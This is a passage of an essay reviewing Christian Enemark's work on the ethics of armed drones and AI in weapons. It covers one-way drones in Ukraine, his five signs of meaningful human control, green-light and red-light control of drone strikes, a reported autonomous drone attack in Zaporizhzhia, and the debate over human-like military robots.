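Project Ploughshares' *How one-way attack drones challenge security norms in Ukraine* describes weapons that can do a useful part of what conventional weapons do at a fraction of the price. The Washington Examiner's *Russia’s drone invasion and the grim realities of remote combat* (2026) describes what they do to people. In one video from Ukraine, a drone enters a building and explodes next to a man cowering in a corner. In another, a soldier tries to fight one off with a stick. These are clear examples of tele-intimate killing, but the book that introduced the term does not cover these weapons.

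Much of Enemark's analysis, including his account of moral injury, also applies to one-way drones, but other parts fit badly. A Reaper operator who decides not to fire can bring the aircraft home with its missiles, whereas the operator of a one-way drone who spares someone may have to waste the weapon. Combined Arms does little in a war where both sides already have large armies in the field. The code suits a powerful state hunting militants far from home better than it suits two armies fighting along a front.

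A year later, Enemark (2024) addressed part of this gap in *Returning the War to Russia*, an article in *Ethics & International Affairs* that assessed Ukraine's drone attacks inside Russia. President Zelenskyy had said in July 2023 that the war was returning to Russia's "symbolic centres and military bases", and that this was fair. Enemark agreed that attacks on the bases were fair, but not attacks on the symbolic centres if they were civilian. At the end of 2023, after Russian missiles and drones had killed 39 people in Ukrainian cities, Ukraine reportedly sent more than seventy drones against the Russian city of Belgorod, and twenty people died. Enemark did not claim to know whether Ukraine had meant to kill civilians.

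He argued that Russian civilians remain protected from attack because they threaten nobody, however unjust their government's invasion. He also rejected "morale bombing", attacking civilians so that they will press their leaders to stop. Britain tried it against German cities from 1942 to 1945, but it strengthened support for the German war effort. He saw little chance that frightened Russians could make Putin withdraw, since the state imprisoned more than twenty thousand people in 2022 for publicly opposing the war.

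RUSI's *How Ukraine’s relentless strikes on Russia could actually boost Putin* (2026) draws the same lesson from the London Blitz. But the targets have become harder to classify. According to Euromaidan Press's *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way*, Ukraine now hits Russia's power grid, ports, shipping and warehouses, and both countries call such targets military. A power station may supply both an arms factory and a hospital. Enemark's distinction between bases and symbolic centres doesn't settle that case, which requires weighing the station's contribution to the war against the harm to civilians.

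The 2024 article is also hard to reconcile with his code. Enemark thought Ukrainian strikes on distant Russian bases were probably discriminate and could weaken Russia's forces. Under Urgent Other-Defence, a reusable drone could attack such a base only to protect someone in immediate danger. The code does not cover one-way drones, so Ukraine could bomb a parked aircraft with a drone that destroys itself but not with one that flies home. There is no obvious moral reason for that difference.

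### Drones that fly beside a pilot

Enemark's next article, *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025), published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, considers armed drones that use AI and fly alongside a crewed fighter jet. The American plan was for one pilot to manage up to five of them. Controlling drones from the jet has a moral advantage over flying them by satellite, because the signal arrives a few seconds sooner, giving the pilot more time to divert a missile if a civilian appears. It also puts a person back in the danger zone, as Combined Arms requires.

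A pilot in combat may not be able to keep up with five fast machines. Military researchers have discussed brain-computer interfaces, devices on or inside the head that pass signals directly between a brain and a machine. Enemark accepts that these might help a pilot intervene faster, but he opposes them for two reasons.

A captured pilot is normally safe from attack because a prisoner is no longer a threat, but a pilot with an implant might still be able to summon a drone from a cell. The captors could kill the pilot or cut the device out, and they might suspect every captured pilot of having one. Enemark also argues that a pilot who receives the drone's data straight into the brain may stop experiencing it as something separate. The pilot would then see no more sense in overriding the machine than in overriding his own thoughts.

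The danger to prisoners arises only with implants, and an air force might reduce it by designing a device that captors could verifiably switch off. The worry about merged thinking also applies to devices worn on the scalp, but it is a conjecture about what such a link would feel like. Other scholars expect instead that people will need brain interfaces to keep up with machines and stay in charge of them. Enemark concedes that the technology may never arrive, but wants governments to consider the ethics now, while they can still decide whether to pursue the research.

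## AI in weapons and human-like military robots

Enemark considered how much of the killing in war may be left to machines in the sixth chapter of *Moralities of Drone Violence* and in written evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. In that evidence, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* (March 2023), he said that disagreement over what "autonomy" means often distracts diplomats from the question of why a weapon should be allowed or banned. He wanted them to look at which of a weapon's functions people still perform.

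Enemark calls handing these functions to AI "devolution", after the British arrangement in which the Scottish government runs health and policing while the UK government keeps control of defence. Similarly, an air force can let software handle take-off, navigation and landing while people keep the "critical functions" of selecting a target and firing at it. Enemark has no serious objection to that. But air forces have practical reasons to go further, because drone crews are hard to recruit, people react slowly, satellite links can fail, and the cameras collect more data than analysts can easily handle.

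### Why he thinks AI cannot make moral decisions

Software can learn to recognize a red cross, a child-sized figure or an AK-47. Enemark argues that recognizing an AK-47 is not enough to discriminate between legitimate and illegitimate targets, because that depends on who is holding it and why. The man with the gun might be a fighter, or a farmer guarding his goats. A soldier judges this from the setting and from what he knows of people, whereas the machine can only use the gun's shape as a proxy for whether the man is a legitimate target.

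Proportionality is a different problem because somebody has to judge whether destroying a bridge, for example, is worth a child's death, and Enemark thinks no calculation can do that. There is no common unit for the two. Some advocates nonetheless treat proportionality as "moral arithmetic", in which a computer gives each possible result a value and a likelihood and works out the best choice.

He also argues that following rules is only part of being ethical. Sometimes both following a rule and breaking it lead to a bad outcome. The rule itself is sometimes wrong, and a soldier does right by disobeying an order or even betraying a leader (Enemark cites a history of the plot to kill Hitler). A soldier may also show mercy to an enemy he has a right to kill.

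In the book, Enemark ties these arguments to metaethics, the study of what morality fundamentally is. He writes that anyone who treats AI as a moral agent must believe that moral properties reduce to physical ones, which some philosophers deny. But even if they are right, human judgement also depends on a physical organ, so anyone who thinks brains can recognise right and wrong needs a further reason to say that no machine could. Enemark's reason is that judgement draws on lived experience. Mercy plausibly requires such experience, but it is less obvious that telling a farmer from a fighter does.

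Enemark defended the claim in person on 29 June 2023, telling the committee that the idea of a machine exercising discrimination or proportionality was "philosophical nonsense, arguably", according to the transcript, UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, replied that other experts think a silicon chip can do anything a human can. Houghton proposed holding back such weapons until someone had proved this. Enemark said that proof was impossible because a machine could not do it. Houghton replied that, in that case, the problems Enemark described would never arise.

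Houghton had a point, because a rule that machines must first pass the test works as a ban if they can never pass it. The danger is that the armed forces would probably decide what counts as passing.

Laura Nolan, a software engineer who gave evidence alongside Enemark, said that a weapon can't weigh civilian deaths against the military value of a strike because only the commander knows that value. This reason for doubt is more practical and doesn't depend on a theory of ethics, but it would be weaker if commanders found a way to give the machine that information.

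### Whether AI would cause fewer unjust deaths

Enemark calls the opposing case "intuitively appealing". Fear, anger and a desire for revenge drive many atrocities, and a machine feels none of them. He quotes the roboticist Ron Arkin, who thinks autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than human soldiers. If Arkin is right, a state that refuses to use autonomous weapons is letting civilians die unnecessarily.

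Enemark replies that AI might reduce the harm in each incident and still make the world more violent. If it speeds up attack and defence until nobody can follow what is happening, conflicts could escalate before anyone can stop them. He also objects to measuring machines against soldiers' past conduct. People might improve, and if their conduct got worse, worse machines would be acceptable under that standard. The worry about escalation is serious but speculative, and Enemark accepts that claims about future outcomes are hard to substantiate. The objection about standards is weaker, because a government could fix the standard at the conduct of its best troops today.

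Enemark's final answer is that even if AI followed the rules better than people do, "much would be lost from the meaning of 'being ethical'" if people took less part in these decisions. That is hard to say to the family of a civilian whom a more accurate machine would have spared. His point about disobedience is a better reply, because it matters to victims as well as to soldiers. A government that orders a massacre needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, but software that always follows orders would carry it out.

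Enemark makes little use of another common argument, that being killed by a machine is an affront to human dignity. Robert Sparrow, for example, compares killing people with robots to mutilating their corpses. Enemark suggests that violence of any kind degrades its victims, so the argument does not apply specially to AI.

### Five signs of meaningful human control

When Enemark gave his evidence, no government in the international talks had unambiguously proposed handing all control of a weapon to AI. But a person can be involved and still control very little. "Meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2014, is the standard that this control must be real. Its content is disputed, and Enemark offered the Lords five signs of it:

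1. **People control the critical functions.** They select the target and fire.
2. **They have time to intervene.** Someone can check the AI's work and override a mistake.
3. **They do not trust the AI too much.** Operators of the Patriot air defence system have failed to override false identifications, with the result that it fired on friendly forces.
4. **Someone can fairly take the blame.** A scapegoat who could neither understand nor stop the machine doesn't count.
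5. **The control is part of the design.** If an operator can hand the firing over to AI by flicking a switch, people will be tempted to flick it.

His own test case is the Harpy, an Israeli "loitering munition" that he likens to a flying mine. Once launched, it searches a large area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into it and explodes. The Harpy selects and attacks its target without needing a link to an operator, so it fails on critical functions and on time to intervene. Its design restricts it to a set area and a set time, but Enemark thinks this is not enough, because civilians may come close to the radar after the launch and the Harpy apparently has no means of detecting them and calling off its attack.

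He doesn't apply the other two signs to the Harpy. Its users have to trust it completely once they lose contact, which looks excessive. But blame seems fairly easy to assign, because the commander knows what the weapon does and chooses where to send it.

The Harpy itself picks the spot it strikes, perhaps long after anyone last checked the ground for civilians. Gunners can't call back an artillery shell either, but it lands soon after they fire it at a place they have chosen, and few people think artillery is beyond human control.

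Nolan told the committee that the Harpy doesn't really use AI. That makes it an odd example for evidence about AI, but it supports Enemark's view that what matters is which functions people keep, because even a very simple machine can take over the critical ones.

### Green lights and red lights

Enemark wants different degrees of human control for different weapons. Under "green-light" control, the AI may recommend a target, but a person must approve the strike. Under "red-light" control, the strike goes ahead unless a person stops it. The weapon must also stop if it loses contact with that person.

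In the book he works out which kind an armed drone needs, according to its target, its purpose and its surroundings:

| What the drone is doing | War, few bystanders (most air and sea) | War, many bystanders (such as a city) | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an object | Red light | Green light | Not applicable |
| Defending itself against an object, such as a missile | Red light | Red light, with more time to intervene | Not applicable |
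| Defending people against an object | Red light | Red light | Not applicable |
| Attacking a person | Green light | Never | Never |
| Defending itself against a person | Green light | Green light | Never |
| Defending people against a person | Red light, with a little more time to intervene | Green light | Green light |

"Never" means that AI may not perform the critical functions even if a person approves each strike. Enemark allows AI more freedom to defend people against an attack than to start one, because speed may save lives. A drone has no life to save, so protecting it matters little. He is strictest about policing, because police exist to protect everyone's life, including a suspect's.

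The table is more useful than a general demand for human control, and it brings Enemark closer to Houghton than their exchange suggests. Houghton gave a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles as his example of a machine that people already trust. Enemark's reasoning about objects and open seas would allow a similar system under red-light control.

Red-light control is hard to reconcile with Enemark's claim that only people can discriminate. Suppose a drone escorting a jet identifies an enemy pilot and will fire in a few seconds unless the person in charge stops it. If that person is busy and does nothing, the pilot dies although nobody has made a judgement about him. Enemark accepts this because there are few bystanders the drone could hit by mistake. That is sensible, but it implies that sensor data is sometimes good enough to decide whom to kill.

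Nolan gave the committee another reason to doubt red-light control. She said people are very bad at supervising a machine that is usually right, because the work is so boring. The week before, she had put a bug into her own code by accepting bad advice from ChatGPT.

Green-light control can also become a formality. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that the American system Maven has helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day, or about one every minute and a half around the clock. An officer who has to approve targets at that speed can exercise little judgment. Enemark's warning about excessive trust covers this danger, but he leaves open whether finding targets in intelligence data is itself a critical function. Moffett thinks AI's role in such decisions has been deadlier for civilians than the emerging risk of "killer robots".

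### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drones were fully autonomous. The drones carried cameras and a small Nvidia computer but had no antenna for contact with an operator. An operator apparently programs the drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, where it picks out something to hit, such as a propane tank.

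*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia has caused without a human in the loop. The evidence comes only from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

Enemark set out his tests three years before this attack, so the following assessment is not his. The drone was attacking an object in a city, which requires a green light under his table. It had no antenna, so nobody could approve or stop the strike. The drone therefore fails his tests on critical functions, time to intervene and design.

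Blame is easier to assign than his argument might suggest. Someone chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. According to Moffett, the drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people who were running for shelter. An operator watching the video might have turned it away and spared them, but might also not have cared.

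### What became of his advice

Enemark made four recommendations to the Lords. The first was to bring Britain's definition of an autonomous weapon closer to the one used by the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The British one covered only a system that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Enemark thought this described some highly sophisticated AI of the future, which made it easy for the Ministry of Defence to promise that it had no plans for autonomous weapons. (His evidence calls the American definition the broader of the two and his book calls it the narrower, but he says in both that it covers more weapons.)

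He also asked the government to:

- leave moral decisions to people and avoid describing AI as a moral agent
- put a specific concept of meaningful human control into its defence AI policy
- work out what that control requires for different kinds of weapon.

By June 2023 he thought Britain was moving towards its allies' definition, because it had signed a joint paper at the United Nations that used similar wording. He called the government's policy a good start but wanted it to cover policing as well as war.

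When the committee reported that December, it agreed with much of this. It called for a working definition of autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. It also wanted meaningful human control at all stages, to preserve human moral agency and ensure compliance with the law. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* explains that the amount of human involvement would depend on the weapon's design, its mission and where it was used, a view very close to Enemark's.

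It is hard to say how much of this was due to Enemark. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports 35 witnesses and nearly 70 written submissions, and Taniel Yusef, who appeared alongside him, also argued for meaningful human control.

In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government welcomed the report in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). That government lost power in July 2024, so the response is a poor guide to British policy in 2026. According to Moffett, more than 70 states had said by September 2026 that they supported moving towards negotiations on a treaty.

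### General AI

In his evidence, Enemark assumed "narrow" AI, which takes over one function at a time. He set aside artificial general intelligence, a single system with human-level ability that controls many functions, as "highly speculative" and so less relevant to the inquiry. Since then, general-purpose models have become able to work as agents, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Moffett reports that the United States used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, in its military operation in Venezuela. Enemark does not return to the question of general AI in the abstract of his 2025 conference paper on military robots.

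His table still works however capable the machine is, because it is based on what people control. His argument about discrimination is easier to challenge. He was thinking of software that recognises a rifle, but a general-purpose model can also take into account reports about the village, the time of day and what the man carrying the rifle was doing that morning. The model may still be wrong, and nobody can punish it if it is. Those are good reasons to keep a person in charge, but they are separate from the objection that the machine can only recognise a shape.

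### Robots that look human

The 2023 book adds a sixth sign of meaningful human control, which is that people avoid anthropomorphism (treating the AI as if it were human). An operator who thinks of a drone as a comrade may trust it too much, or blame it for something a person did. Enemark thought even the name "loyal wingman" was slightly anthropomorphic, though he later used it in the title of an article.

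He has since become more tolerant of anthropomorphism. In his current project he proposes "responsible anthropomorphism" for military robots, an idea he outlined in a June 2025 conference paper, *Anthropomorphic warbots and artificial humanity*. He argues that a universal ban on anthropomorphism would be impractical, because people have a deeply ingrained habit of making sense of things by seeing human qualities in them. It would also be undesirable, since soldiers might find it easier to trust a robot with some human characteristics.

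Enemark considers human-like military robots in three roles: assistants to soldiers, users of force and victims. A robot that carries supplies might work better with a platoon if it answers in a human voice. If an armed robot kills a civilian, people may blame the robot instead of its commander. If the enemy damages a robot that a platoon has grown fond of, someone may risk his life to rescue it.

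Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, argue against giving military robots a human shape at all. One danger they describe is that people will mistake humans for robots. If armed robots walk on two legs, a frightened soldier has reason to shoot at any distant figure before it gets close, and the figure may be a civilian. A soldier who murders a civilian could also claim he mistook the victim for a robot.

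The second danger is attachment. Mamak and Kowalczewska cite an experiment by Nijssen and colleagues in which some people hesitated to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans. Soldiers have held funerals for robots. Mamak and Kowalczewska accept that people also grow attached to machines that don't look human, so a non-human shape would reduce this danger but not remove it. They think it would almost entirely remove the danger of mistaken identity.

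Enemark's point about impracticality doesn't rebut Mamak and Kowalczewska, because an army can decline to buy a robot with a head and two arms even if it can't stop soldiers from naming one. To defend the human shape, Enemark would have to show that its benefits are worth the risk to civilians. Mamak and Kowalczewska mention one possible benefit, which is that stairs, doors and equipment are made for human bodies. Trust is a less convincing benefit, given how much Enemark has written about the danger of trusting machines too much. A human voice is easier to defend than a human shape, because giving an army's supply robot a voice won't lead anyone to shoot a civilian by mistake.

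He may answer this in his book for Oxford University Press, *Anthropomorphic Robots and Ethical Human-Machine Warfare*. In late November 2026 the University of Southampton still listed it as a current project.
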